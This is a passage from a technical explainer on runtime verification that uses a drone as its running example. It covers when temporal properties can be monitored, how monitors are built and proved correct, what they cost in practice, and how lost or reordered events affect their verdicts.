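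Grosen and colleagues also replace the verdict "inconclusive" with two numbers, the shortest times until the monitor could report "satisfied" or "violated". In their example, an event *b* must occur between 20 and 40 seconds after the start. If the monitor has observed only some other event, at 5.1 seconds, "satisfied" is at least 14.9 seconds away and "violated" at least 34.9. For P3, if the drone is still in the air 12 seconds after a first warning, the monitor cannot report a violation for another 48 seconds. It can never report "satisfied", so that time is infinite.

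For deterministic timed Muller automata, an algorithm can compute both numbers. They are only minimum waits, so a verdict that could come in 48 seconds may never come. If both numbers are infinite, the prefix is ugly and the engineer can switch the monitor off. If they are finite, the program can save computing power by not checking for a new verdict until the shorter time has passed. It must still check eventually, even if no new event arrives, because the 60 seconds in P3 can run out while the drone sends nothing.

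### Violations that no program can recognise

The proof that safety properties are monitorable shows that a bad prefix exists, but not that a program can recognise one. Suppose the drone accepts flight scripts from its users, and the operator requires that it never accept a script that would run forever. This is a safety property because the violation occurs as soon as the drone accepts such a script. But Turing's halting theorem implies that no program can determine for every script whether it would run forever, so no monitor can catch every violation.

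Other rules can be monitored only partly. If the operator forbids scripts that would ever delete the flight log, a monitor can run each script on a simulated copy of the drone and raise an alarm if the deletion occurs. It will eventually catch every violation, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take, and it can never clear a harmless script that runs forever.

Viswanathan and Kim built this concern into their definition of monitorability, which requires that a program can eventually recognise every bad prefix. Their definition admits only safety properties, and Aceto and colleagues note that it excludes some of those. It excludes no safety property written as an LTL formula over recorded events, because a finite state machine can always recognise the bad prefixes. The requirement matters when a basic statement in the formula depends on a difficult calculation. An engineer who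 writes *script_is_safe* in a formula should be able to name the program that computes it and say how long that program takes.

The same limit applies to some timed properties. Grosen and colleagues show that no algorithm can take an arbitrary nondeterministic timed Büchi automaton and a prefix and always return the right verdict. To determine whether the verdict is "satisfied" before the first event, the algorithm would have to decide whether the automaton accepts every trace, which is undecidable. An algorithm can compute the verdicts if it also receives an automaton for the negated property. Engineers can get both automata from a metric temporal logic formula by translating the formula and its negation, as long as none of its time intervals consists of a single instant. Every verdict is therefore computable for these formulas, although the general question of their monitorability is still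 open.

### Properties that compare several runs

Suppose the site contains a confidential hall, and its owner wants nobody listening to the drone's radio traffic to find out that the drone has photographed it. A monitor could record every event of a flight and still be unable to determine whether the flight kept the secret, because that depends on whether the drone could have produced the same radio traffic on a flight that avoided the hall. If it couldn't have, a listener can infer from the traffic that the drone went there.

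A hyperproperty is a property that relates several runs to each other, and the kind of secrecy in this example is called opacity. In Bollig's definition, a system is opaque if the observer can never know that the secret event has occurred. At every point in a run with the event, there must be another run that looks the same to the observer so far and in which the event has not occurred. The definition allows the observer to learn that the event has not occurred. If that would also be harmful, as with a person's health status, the owner needs a stricter version that hides whether or not the event has occurred.

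To check opacity, an engineer needs a model that includes possible runs that did not happen. The problem is PSPACE-complete for a finite model and undecidable for a timed one. Recording more flights does not replace the model, because if no recorded flight outside the hall matches a given flight inside it, the matching flight may not have taken place yet.

Some comparisons are easier to monitor. The owner could require that any two flights with the same public orders produce the same radio traffic, whatever their confidential orders. Two recorded flights with the same public orders but different traffic are enough to prove a violation. A monitor has to store earlier flights and compare each new one with them, and it cannot confirm the rule for all flights, however many pairs match. Bonakdarpour, Finkbeiner and others have developed monitoring methods for such specifications.

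### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy for P4 is the one-hour deadline, which turns it into a safety property but changes its meaning. A drone that always meets the deadline also satisfies P4, but one that takes 61 minutes violates only the new rule. An alarm therefore means that the drone is late, and the operator should not conclude that it will never serve the request. A shorter deadline will cause more alarms about requests that the drone would have served anyway.

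If no deadline makes sense, a model of the system can rule out some continuations. Suppose a drone with a burnt-out motor never flies again and therefore never serves another request. A monitor that uses this model can report a violation of P4 as soon as the motor burns out while a request is waiting, but that verdict is wrong if a technician later replaces the motor. Under the model, P4 becomes strongly monitorable, because after every prefix a request could arrive and the motor could then burn out.

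Adding a model of the system can also make a monitorable property unmonitorable. The rule "the drone fires its distress flare at some time, or it takes photographs again and again" is monitorable because the flare could go off at any moment and make the rule true. If the model describes a drone with no flare, only the second half remains, which has the unmonitorable form G F *p*. The engineer should therefore repeat the check with the model included. Bollig proves that monitorability remains decidable for a finite model and an LTL property, even if the observer cannot see every event.

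A monitor may still be worthwhile for a property that is only weakly monitorable. Ferrando and Cardoso propose partial monitors, which check a property as far as they can. For the patrol rule, a partial monitor would report "satisfied" on days when the drone starts in another mode. On patrol days, it would stop checking after the first event and notify the operator. This is more helpful than reporting "inconclusive" indefinitely, because the operator learns that another method has to cover the rest of the day. A partial monitor would not help with P4, because it would have to stop before the first event.

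A more general way out is to decide how much the monitor has to achieve. Aceto and colleagues treat monitorability as a scale on which more properties qualify as the requirements on the monitor become weaker:

- A sound monitor never reports a wrong verdict. Every property has one, because a program that always reports "inconclusive" is never wrong.
- An informative monitor is sound and reaches a verdict on at least one trace. This level corresponds to weak monitorability.
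- A persistently informative monitor can still reach a verdict after every prefix, which corresponds to strong monitorability.
- A partially complete monitor catches every violation, as for P1, or every satisfaction, as for F *landed*.
- A complete monitor catches both.

Completeness is a very strong requirement if a trace may stop at any moment, as the drone's does when it loses power. The empty trace then counts as a finished run that either satisfies or violates the property, so a complete monitor would have to give a verdict before the first event. Because a conclusive verdict is permanent, it would also apply to every longer trace, so the property would have to be true of all traces or of none. Even the rule about the tenth recorded height has no complete monitor, because the trace might stop after nine readings.

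*An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues) suggests choosing the level of monitorability by the monitor's purpose. If a critical component receives input from untrusted software, the monitor has to catch every violation of the input rules. If a team uses monitoring as an extra way to find bugs, a monitor that catches only some of them is still useful. The monitor for the single formula that joins P1 and P4 catches every flight across the fence, so it could serve as a debugging aid, but not as the only protection against neglected requests.

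Another way to demand less of a monitor is to accept provisional verdicts such as "presumably true", but these can be nearly arbitrary for properties with no good or bad prefixes. Amjad and colleagues describe a light that flashes on and off forever, as a drone's position light might, and the property that it is on infinitely often. The provisional verdict depends only on whether the light is on when the observation ends, so it changes with every flash, and an operator could read "presumably false" about a light that works correctly.

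P4 is probably best handled with both a model checker and a monitor. Before the flight, the model checker determines whether the drone's scheduling program eventually serves every request, assuming that the hardware works and bad weather ends. During the flight, the monitor checks the one-hour version of P4.

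## Building the monitor and checking that it is correct

An engineer with a monitorable formula still needs a program that reads the trace and outputs the right verdict at every step. A few handwritten lines are enough for P5, "it does not take off before a self-test has passed". Handwritten monitors are more error-prone for formulas with several nested operators, so many tools generate the monitor from the formula.

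### From a formula to a state machine

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, describes how to turn an LTL formula into a state machine with a verdict attached to each state. The machine tracks whether the run can still satisfy the property and whether it can still violate it. When only one of these remains possible, the verdict is conclusive.

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying the property. Translate the negated formula into another one, which accepts the violating traces.
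2. In each automaton, mark every state from which an accepting run still exists.
3. Treat both as automata for finite traces. Each now accepts a prefix if it can be in a marked state after reading it.
4. Make both automata deterministic. If an automaton could be in any of several states after some prefix, the deterministic version has a single state that stands for the whole set.
5. Run both on the same events. If the automaton for the negation rejects the prefix, no continuation can violate the property, and the verdict is "satisfied". If the automaton for the property rejects it, the verdict is "violated". If both accept it, the verdict is "inconclusive".
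6. Merge states that always lead to the same verdicts. This gives the smallest deterministic monitor for the formula.

The formula for P5 is ¬*takeoff* W *passed*. Its automaton starts in a state called *waiting* and stays there until the self-test passes or the drone takes off. If the self-test passes, the automaton moves to *cleared* and stays there permanently. No arrow leaves *waiting* for a take-off without a pass, so the run ends if that happens. The automaton for the negation also starts in *waiting*. It moves to *broken* if the drone takes off without a pass, and its run ends if the self-test passes first.

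An accepting run exists from all four states, so step 2 marks them all. Step 4 only adds an unmarked state, *ended*, to each automaton for the missing arrows. Three combinations of states can then occur:

| Situation | Automaton for P5 | Automaton for its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither event so far | *waiting* | *waiting* | inconclusive |
| the self-test passed in time | *cleared* | *ended* | satisfied |
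| the drone took off untested | *ended* | *broken* | violated |

Two short flights show the monitor at work:

| Step | Flight A | Verdict | Flight B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing happens | inconclusive | nothing happens | inconclusive |
| 2 | self-test passes | satisfied | take-off | violated |
| 3 | take-off | satisfied | self-test passes | violated |

The monitor can stop after step 2 in both flights, because no arrow leads out of a state with a conclusive verdict. The stricter formula ¬*takeoff* U *passed* would give the same monitor, because no finite prefix can show that a drone will wait on the ground forever.

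Marking the states in step 2 lets the monitor report a verdict as early as possible. Some other methods look for a prefix that shows, part by part, why the formula is false, so their result depends on how the engineer wrote the formula. Bauer and colleagues give the example G(*p* ∨ F *false*), which is equivalent to G *p* because *false* never becomes true. If *p* fails, such a method keeps waiting for evidence about F *false* and never reports the violation. The construction by Bauer and colleagues reports it immediately, because no accepting run remains. A contradiction like this can easily end up inside a long formula that combines several rules, even though nobody would write this example by hand.

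Giving early verdicts can require a very large monitor. A Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than its formula, and making it deterministic can increase its size exponentially again. For a formula of length *n*, the monitor may therefore need on the order of 2^(2^*n*) states, which is about four billion for *n* = 5. Kupferman and Vardi proved that some formulas require doubly exponential size. A program can avoid the second increase by skipping step 4 and storing the set of states each automaton could be in while the system runs. This saves memory but takes more computing time at each event.

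The worst case seems to be rare. Bauer and colleagues applied their program (available as *LTL3 Tools*) to 97 LTL formulas from a survey of real specifications. For 54, the monitor had about as many states as the formula had symbols. The other 43 were like P4, and their monitors had a single state with the verdict "inconclusive".

### A cheaper method for rules about the past

P5 can also be stated using only the present and the past, as "whenever the drone takes off, a self-test has passed at that step or an earlier one." In symbols, this is *takeoff* → O *passed*, where O ("once") means "now or at some earlier step". Havelund and Roşu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* shows how to monitor such formulas without automata.

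Their method uses the fact that the value of a past-time operator depends only on the current step and the one before it. O *passed*, for example, takes the same values as the stream *tested* in the RTLola version of P5. The monitor therefore stores two truth values for each part of the formula, one for the previous step and one for the current step. At each event it evaluates the smallest parts first and works up to the whole formula. For flight B, it computes:

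| Part of the formula | Step 1: nothing | Step 2: take-off | Step 3: self-test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *passed* | false | false | true |
| O *passed* | false | false | true |
| *takeoff* | false | true | false |
| *takeoff* → O *passed* | true | false (alarm) | true |

The formula has four parts, so the monitor needs eight bits. In general, memory grows in proportion to the number of parts, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of parts times the length of the trace. Bauer and colleagues point out that a more efficient method always has a drawback. It may cover fewer properties, require longer formulas for some of them, or do more work while the system runs.

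The past-time monitor also gives less information. The formula is true again in step 3, so the program has to store the alarm separately if the operator wants a permanent verdict. On flight A, the monitor never reports "satisfied" and keeps evaluating the formula until the drone shuts down.

A past-time monitor needs an assumption about what happened before it started. Havelund and Roşu assume that the system had always been in the state of the first event. This is reasonable for a drone that has been sitting on its pad. But if the monitor restarts between the self-test and take-off, it loses the record that the self-test passed and raises a false alarm at take-off.

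### Why deadlines and data need more memory

One bit is enough to record whether a self-test has ever passed. If the operator requires a pass within the last ten minutes, the monitor must store the time of the latest pass. Some time limits require a longer record. Suppose the drone may take a photograph only if it had radio contact between 30 and 60 seconds earlier. The latest contact may be only five seconds old, which is too recent to count, so the monitor must store the contact history for the whole minute. At ten readings a second, that takes 600 bits.

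Deadlines can also delay the verdict. Schneider, Basin and colleagues give an example in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. Two events occur at time 1, and each needs a matching event one or two time units later. One match arrives at time 2, and the next event of any kind arrives at time 5. The monitor reports the missing match only at time 5, although the deadline passed after time 3. An engineer can shorten this delay by adding regular clock signals to the trace.

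Data values are a bigger problem because the monitor may have to track many objects at once. In the one-hour version of P4, serving request 17 must not count as serving request 18. The monitor has to store an arrival time for every open request, so no fixed amount of memory is enough unless the site limits how many requests can be open.

A common solution is trace slicing, which the tool PyMOP uses in *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025). PyMOP divides the trace into one slice per object and runs a copy of the same small monitor on each slice. One of its rules flags programs that check their permission to use a file and then open it, because an attacker could replace the file in between. Without slicing, the monitor would raise a false alarm if the program checked one file and opened another. Slicing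 can produce a very large number of monitors, about 5.7 million when PyMOP was evaluated on the tests of 1,463 projects.

Early verdicts are even harder to reach when formulas include arithmetic on data. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) covers formulas that combine temporal operators with linear arithmetic on values from the same or different steps. To report "violated" as early as possible, a monitor has to determine whether any future values could still satisfy the formula. No algorithm can do this for all such formulas, but it is possible for some restricted classes.

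### Attaching the monitor to the system

A monitor can run inside the drone's control program or outside it, as a separate program or device. The control program can wait for each verdict or continue without it. These choices affect overhead, which is the extra time and memory that monitoring costs the system, and detection delay:

| Arrangement | Overhead for the control program | Detection delay |
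|---|---|---|
| Inside, program waits | the full time of every check | only the check itself |
| Inside, program runs on | recording the event and sharing the processor | time in the queue, then the check |
| Outside, program waits | sending the event and waiting for the reply | a message to the monitor, then the check |
| Outside, program runs on | sending the event, or nothing if the monitor can read existing messages | a message, time in the queue, then the check |

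Waiting for the verdict makes sense for P5, because the drone takes off only once per flight and a delay of a few milliseconds does no harm. It also lets the control program refuse the take-off command if the check fails. For P1 and P2, the monitor checks ten readings a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. If the control program waited 20 milliseconds for each check, it would lose a fifth of its time, and the drone could fly worse as a result. A separate monitor that reads the position messages avoids this delay.

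If the program keeps running without waiting for the monitor, the monitor has to process events as fast as they arrive. Suppose a system produces 5,000 events a second and the monitor can process 4,000. After one minute, 60,000 events are waiting. If a violation happens then, the operator will learn of it 15 seconds late. The delay keeps growing as long as the rates stay the same.

Many tools put some code inside the monitored program and run the rest in a separate process. Havelund and Roşu's PathExplorer inserts code into a Java program that sends an event whenever a relevant condition changes, and a separate process checks the events against the formula. The inserted code, called instrumentation, can be small, but it determines which events the monitor receives.

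The engineer must also decide what happens when the monitor receives an event it has no rule for, such as a message from a new sensor. PathExplorer's components ignore such events. In the formal model of Francalanza and colleagues, the monitor stops with an inconclusive verdict while the system keeps running. Ignoring the event keeps the monitor running, but it may then miss something important, such as a *takeoff* message that has been renamed. Stopping avoids a verdict based on a misunderstood trace but leaves the rest of the flight unchecked, so the operator should be told.

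### Measured overheads

Shen and colleagues ran 290,133 tests from 1,463 open-source Python projects with and without the monitoring tool PyMOP, which checked 73 specifications at once. Most of the specifications covered the correct use of Python's own functions, and the rest covered popular libraries. With the best of the four algorithms they compared for managing monitors, the median project's tests took 5.78 times as long as without monitoring. The mean was 12.33 times and the maximum 848.76 times, and monitoring added at most about 3.7 hours. With the simplest algorithm, the mean was 33.96 times.

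The most complex of the four algorithms performed best overall, but it was fastest on only 69.3% of the 1,437 projects on which all four finished. It avoids creating monitors that can never reach a relevant verdict, and the calculations this requires sometimes take more time than they save. It was also the only algorithm that finished on every project. The others sometimes exceeded four hours or 15 gigabytes of memory, often because they had created too many monitors.

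These ratios probably overstate the slowdown for a long-running program, because half of the test suites took 1.1 seconds or less without monitoring, and inserting the instrumentation alone took about half a second. The study covers only tests, not programs in everyday use. The drone's monitor has much less to check, with five properties and ten readings a second, although its processor is probably slower than a server's.

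The method of instrumentation affected the number of recorded violations even more than it affected the speed. The simplest method, which replaces ordinary Python functions with versions that also report an event, recorded 742 violations. An extension that also replaces functions built into the Python interpreter recorded 5,813, with the same specifications and about the same instrumentation time. An engineer who used only the simple method would have seen about an eighth as many violations and might have overestimated how well the software met the specifications.

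Instrumentation can also take up most of the total time. In a comparison covering 840 projects and 22 specifications, the analysis tool DynaPyt took 38,385 seconds in total, of which 29,382 went into changing the programs' code before any checking began. PyMOP took 9,020 seconds in total, including 590 for instrumentation, even though it monitored more code than DynaPyt, which left out the projects' libraries.

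### Who checks the monitor

Francalanza and colleagues note that engineers usually treat monitors as part of the trusted computing base, the components everyone has to rely on. They want each requirement on a monitor stated separately. Besides reporting only real violations, a monitor may have to catch every violation, leave the system's behaviour unchanged, and give the same result for the same observations. A monitor can meet one of these requirements and still fail another.

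Comparing tools is a practical way to find errors in them. When Shen and colleagues ran PyMOP alongside DynaPyt and a related tool, DyLin, each side found violations that the other had missed. A bug had prevented DynaPyt and DyLin from recording some violations, and PyMOP had missed events that occurred before the testing framework loaded it.

Even a published algorithm can miss a violation. Havelund and Roşu's generated program, as printed, evaluates the formula at the first event but reports violations only from the second event on. If the drone's first recorded event were an untested take-off, the program would raise no alarm. Bauer and colleagues prove that their mathematical construction gives the right verdict for every LTL formula and every prefix, but the proof does not cover the program that implements it.

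VeriMon narrows this gap with a computer-checked proof. Schneider and colleagues wrote its algorithm in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small, well-understood core checks every step of a proof. They proved that the algorithm's output matches the meaning of every formula in a large part of metric first-order temporal logic, which combines deadlines with data values. Isabelle then generated an executable program from the algorithm. The definitions and proofs took about 3,000 lines.

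The proof does not cover the programs that read the formula and the event log. If the first of these misread "60" as "600", VeriMon would check the wrong rule. Users also have to trust Isabelle's code generator, the compiler and the hardware. The proof assumes that time stamps never go backwards, so it would not apply to a drone whose clock jumps back by a second after a satellite correction. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) describes the verified algorithm as a simplified variant of the one in an existing tool, MonPoly, so the proof does not show that MonPoly is correct.

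The simplification made VeriMon slower. On one formula with past and future operators, it processed about 4,000 events a second, compared with MonPoly's 23,000. But VeriMon can serve as a reference for testing faster tools. Schneider and colleagues gave random inputs to VeriMon and two unverified monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, and found that both unverified monitors sometimes gave output that did not match the standard meaning of a formula.

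Adding a language feature requires new proofs. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* describes VeriMon+, an extension of VeriMon that adds calculations such as sums and averages. In *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, Zingg, Krstić and colleagues allowed rules to refer to themselves, and they also had to prove that this worked correctly with the existing algorithm.

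Copilot generates C code from stream equations, and its users need to know whether that code computes what the equations specify. A companion tool, CopilotVerifier, tries to prove this separately for each monitor by comparing the equations with an intermediate form of the compiled code. A successful proof shows that both give the same outputs for the same inputs. The proof does not cover the final translation into machine code, the software that supplies the sensor values, or whether the equations express what the operator wants. According to Schneider and colleagues, Bohrer and others extended verification below the source code with a chain of proofs that ends in a verified compiler, but its logic cannot easily express deadlines.

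Engineers can put monitors built with RTLola, or with R2U2, a monitoring system for aircraft and spacecraft, on a separate reconfigurable chip. The monitor then takes no computing time from the control program and can keep running if that program crashes, provided it has its own power supply and still receives the sensor signals. Its verdicts may still be wrong. RTLola's checks for circular definitions and memory use do not show that the circuit computes the equations, and neither would a proof of the monitoring algorithm alone. Showing this requires a further proof or tests of the finished chip.

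None of these methods is necessary for P5. The monitor has three states and four possible inputs, because at each step the self-test may or may not pass and the drone may or may not take off. An engineer can test all twelve combinations in a few minutes. These tests would not reveal that the drone's software sends *passed* when the self-test starts instead of when it succeeds.

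## Checking that the monitor sees enough

Even a monitor with a complete correctness proof checks only the trace it receives, so its verdict about the drone can be wrong if the trace is inaccurate or incomplete. Before relying on a verdict, an engineer has to find out which events are not recorded, what can happen between two readings, how large the sensor errors can be, and which messages can get lost.

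### Faults that no sensor records

Suppose a drone's propeller blade cracks and the drone has no sensor for cracks. An observer can still infer the crack if it affects something the drone records, such as vibration. A system is diagnosable if, whenever the fault occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has occurred. Bollig expresses this as a formula that amounts to G(*fault* → F K O *fault*), where O means "now or at some earlier step" and K means "the observer knows". The observer knows that the fault has occurred if it has occurred in every run of the model that would have produced the same observations so far.

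Bollig compares four small systems. Applied to the drone, the observer receives one vibration reading per step, and a drone with intact propellers always gives the reading "smooth":

| System | Readings from the crack onwards | Can the observer infer the crack? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "smooth" twice, then "rough" forever | yes | two steps |
| B | "smooth" forever | no | |
| C | one missing reading, then "smooth" forever | yes | none |
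| D | "smooth" for any finite number of steps, then "rough" forever | yes | no upper limit |

In system B, a cracked and an intact propeller produce identical readings, so no program can tell them apart and only another sensor would help. (Bollig's example of opacity, the kind of secrecy that the owner of the confidential hall wanted, has the same form.) System D is diagnosable because every cracked propeller eventually runs rough, but the model sets no limit on how long the rough readings take to start. Even a correct monitor for the rule "land within 60 seconds of a crack" could therefore miss the deadline in system D. Only systems A and C satisfy Bollig's bounded form of diagnosability, which requires the observer to know about the fault within a fixed number of steps.

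An engineer can check diagnosability with a model checker before the flight, but the result depends on the model. In system C, the observer has to count the steps and notice that one has no reading. If the radio link also sometimes loses a reading, a missing one no longer proves anything. System A stops being diagnosable if dirt on an intact blade can make it run rough for the rest of the flight.

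### What can happen between two readings

The drone normally records its height ten times a second. Suppose nine readings in a row go missing, leaving only 114 m at the start of a second and 117 m at the end. Both are below the 120 m limit, and their robustness is 3 m. Whether they are enough to show that the drone stayed below the limit in between depends on how fast it can climb and descend.

If the drone's top vertical speed is 10 m/s, its highest possible path from 114 m to 117 m in one second is to climb at full speed and then descend at full speed. It climbs for *t* seconds and descends for 1 − *t* seconds, so 114 + 10*t* = 117 + 10(1 − *t*). This gives *t* = 0.65 and a peak of 120.5 m, so the drone may have been at or above the 120 m limit for up to a tenth of a second. At a top speed of 5 m/s, the same calculation gives a peak of 118 m, so the drone cannot have reached the limit.

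If a drone has a top vertical speed *v* and its height readings *h*₁ and *h*₂ are taken *T* seconds apart, the greatest height it could have reached between them is (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *vT*)/2. This bound is cautious because a real drone cannot switch from climbing to descending instantly. If each reading can be wrong by up to *e* metres, both true heights may be *e* higher than recorded, which raises the bound by *e*.

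Although the monitor for P2, the 120 m limit, can never report "satisfied" for a whole flight, it can give a conclusive verdict on a second that is already over. That verdict is "satisfied" if the highest possible height is below 120 m, and "violated" if a reading is at least 120 m even after subtracting *e*. In all other cases it must be "inconclusive":

| Readings | Top vertical speed | Sensor error | Highest possible height | Verdict for that second |
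|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 m, 117 m | 10 m/s | none | 120.5 m | inconclusive |
| 114 m, 117 m | 5 m/s | none | 118 m | satisfied |
| 114 m, 117 m | 5 m/s | up to 1.5 m | 119.5 m | satisfied |
| 114 m, 117 m | 5 m/s | up to 2 m | 120 m | inconclusive |
| 117 m, 121 m | 5 m/s | up to 2 m | 123.5 m | inconclusive |
| 117 m, 122 m | 5 m/s | up to 2 m | 124 m | violated |

An operator who does not want to miss any violation can lower the alarm threshold. With ten readings a second, a top speed of 5 m/s and an error of up to 2 m, the drone can rise at most 2.25 m above the larger of two consecutive readings in the time between them. An alarm at 117.75 m therefore catches every violation. It also causes false alarms, for example when the drone is at 116 m and the altimeter reads 2 m too high.

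These guarantees hold only if the two limits they assume are correct. A strong updraught might lift the drone faster than its motors can, and an altimeter that measures air pressure drifts when the weather changes. It is difficult even to state a maximum error for software that estimates distances from camera images.

### Lost, repeated and reordered events

Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and missing telemetry from drones can cause spurious readings that force engineers to adjust their monitors by hand. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) model such disturbances as combinations of four basic changes to a trace. Loss removes a step, reordering swaps two neighbouring steps, corruption replaces a step with another, and stutter repeats a step. They ask which properties are immune to a given disturbance,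 and for which properties a monitor's verdict remains trustworthy. Researchers had defined "immune" and "trustworthy" in several ways that do not seem to be equivalent. Ferguson and colleagues propose a logic for stating these definitions precisely and comparing them.

The effects on two of the drone's properties are easy to work out by hand:

| Disturbance | P1: never leaves the fence | P5: no take-off before a passed self-test |
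|---|---|---|
| Loss | can cause a miss, but never a false alarm | a lost pass causes a false alarm, a lost take-off a miss |
| Reordering | no effect | a false alarm or a miss if the two events change places |
| Stutter | no effect | no effect |
| Corruption | a false alarm or a miss | a false alarm or a miss |

Stutter does affect P3, the 60-second landing rule, if the monitor counts 600 steps instead of using timestamps. Repeated readings make the count reach 600 before 60 seconds have passed, and lost readings make it reach 600 too late.

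An alarm for P1 remains valid even if other events are lost, because one recorded position outside the fence proves the violation. An alarm for P5 depends on there having been no earlier pass, so losing the message that reported a pass can cause a false alarm. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) calls an incident monotone-witness if a finite set of events proves it and further events cannot invalidate the proof, as with P1. To conclude that something did not happen, a monitor also needs evidence that its record is complete.

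Sequence numbers provide part of that evidence. If the drone numbers its messages and the monitor has received 41 and 43, then message 42 exists but is lost or late. The monitor for P5 can wait for it before raising an alarm. But if the last message before a quiet period is lost, no higher number arrives during that period to reveal the gap. Kekatos and colleagues therefore have each sender regularly transmit a beacon, a short message with the current time and the highest number used so far. The monitor also needs its own clock to detect a missing beacon, because a clock driven by the drone's messages would stop whenever they did.

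Once the monitor holds every message up to the number in a beacon, its record is complete up to the beacon's time. Kekatos and colleagues call this time the evidence frontier and attach it to each verdict. The monitor then reports "no untested take-off up to 10:14:30" instead of "no untested take-off so far". That verdict remains true even if the radio fails a second later, provided that the sender's messages are truthful and its time stamps never run backwards. However, the operator has to read the time along with the verdict, because the verdict becomes increasingly out of date during a long radio failure.

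Sometimes the missing events cannot be recovered. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) mentions an algorithm by Joshi and others that determines whether a monitor for a given LTL formula can still be sound despite a temporary loss of events, and builds one if so. Another approach is to estimate what was lost. Stoller and others recorded only some of a program's events to reduce overhead, then filled the gaps with a statistical model of the program and calculated the probability that the run satisfied the property.

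Ancona and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional Mars rover that is due to receive a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is driving autonomously, 90% of the messages are pings, which change nothing, 5% are commands to drive at maximum speed, 3% to stop and 2% to drive at low speed. If one message is missing, the probability that the rover should still be in autonomous mode is 0.9. If two are missing, the probability that both were pings is 0.81. The probability that the rover should be in autonomous mode is slightly higher, because the first lost message could have been a command to drive at low speed and the second a command to return to autonomous driving. They distinguish these two probabilities, and an engineer has to decide which one a rule should use.

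Such estimates assume that loss does not depend on a message's content. If a fault or an attacker blocks mainly stop commands, the probability that a missing message is a stop command is much higher than 3%.

### Several observers

If two machines record events with their own clocks, the monitor may be unable to tell which event came first. Suppose a second drone may enter a narrow passage only after the first has left it. The first drone records its exit at 0.2 seconds past ten o'clock, and the second records its entry at 0.3 seconds past. If the clocks can differ by up to half a second, either event may have come first, and the verdict must be inconclusive. The monitor could reach a conclusive verdict if the recorded times were more than half a second apart, or if the second drone had entered in response to a message the first sent after leaving.

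A monitor can check every order of events that the clocks allow and report a conclusive verdict if each order gives the same result. The computation grows quickly, since ten events within the uncertain half second can have 3,628,800 different orders. Kekatos and colleagues exclude rules about the order of events closer together than the clock difference.

According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), most work on monitoring distributed systems assumed that no machine crashes and that no message is lost, corrupted, duplicated or reordered. Kekatos and colleagues prove that a monitor's verdicts can depend on this assumption. Suppose the operator allows only one drone at a time in the confidential hall. The monitor has received a report that drone 1 is inside and nothing from drone 2. Drone 2 may never have entered, or it may have entered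 and had its report blocked by an attacker. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so if it has to answer "violated" or "not violated" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them.

Therefore, no monitor for such a rule can be sound, always decisive and always on time. The proof does not apply if one drone can observe the whole violation, if messages have a maximum delay (so a longer silence shows that no message was sent), or if the monitor can wait indefinitely. In all other cases, a monitor that is never wrong and always answers on time must be able to answer "unknown".

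Kekatos and colleagues tested their approach on a surveillance swarm of four vehicles. Across three scenarios (no fault, a lost message and a jammed vehicle), nine incidents involved several vehicles at once. Monitors that each watched only one vehicle wrongly gave the all-clear for all nine, a central monitor that could not detect missing messages did so for three, and the full method did so for none. In another experiment, the beacons took up only 24 of the 364 bytes that each vehicle sent per time window. The monitor wrongly gave the all-clear in 25 of 72 checks without the beacons and in none of 69 with them, though it returned "unknown" in 26 of those 69.

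These figures come from a small swarm and a few chosen faults, and some experiments used a simulated network. They are better evidence for the theory than for how often a real fleet would get the answer "unknown".

Two further experiments revealed gaps that are easy to overlook. In one, the monitor checked a rule that the vehicles must keep every sector under observation. When the monitor treated a silent vehicle as having left the swarm, it wrongly reported 24 times that the rule was met. Requiring vehicles to report their departure in a numbered message solved the problem.

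In the other experiment, a relay station was destroyed along with messages it had not yet forwarded. When the station had numbered the messages itself, its replacement started a new series, and the loss went undetected for the remaining 22 time steps of the mission. The gap appeared after 7 steps when the vehicles numbered their own messages, because the affected vehicle then sent its next report. Only attaching the evidence frontier to each verdict prevented false all-clears entirely, but the verdicts were then 4.3 steps old on average. To recover the lost messages, the vehicles also had to keep copies until the central monitor confirmed receipt.

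### When monitors crash

A site could use several monitors to avoid depending on one. But if a monitor stops responding, the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is only slow, so none can safely wait for the rest. *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring* (Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers, 2014) studies this problem. In its model, each monitor writes its observations to a shared memory, reads what the others have written, and gives one final opinion. Together, the opinions must show whether the system is in a legal state.

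In their main example, the state is legal if every request has an acknowledgement and every acknowledgement belongs to a request. Suppose four monitors have each observed one event and report one after another:

| Monitors that have reported | Events they have observed | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | request A | no |
| 1 and 2 | request A, acknowledgement A | yes |
| 1 to 3 | the same, and request B | no |
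| 1 to 4 | the same, and acknowledgement B | yes |

Monitor 1 has to give an opinion that means "illegal", because it may be the only monitor still running. When monitor 2 adds the acknowledgement, the state becomes legal, but monitor 1 cannot withdraw its opinion. If the system restarts as soon as any monitor reports "false", it will restart unnecessarily. In this sequence, the monitors could instead report the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last monitor to write can read everything the others have written, so the highest number is based on all their observations. If that number is odd, something is unacknowledged. This works, but it uses four different opinions instead of two.

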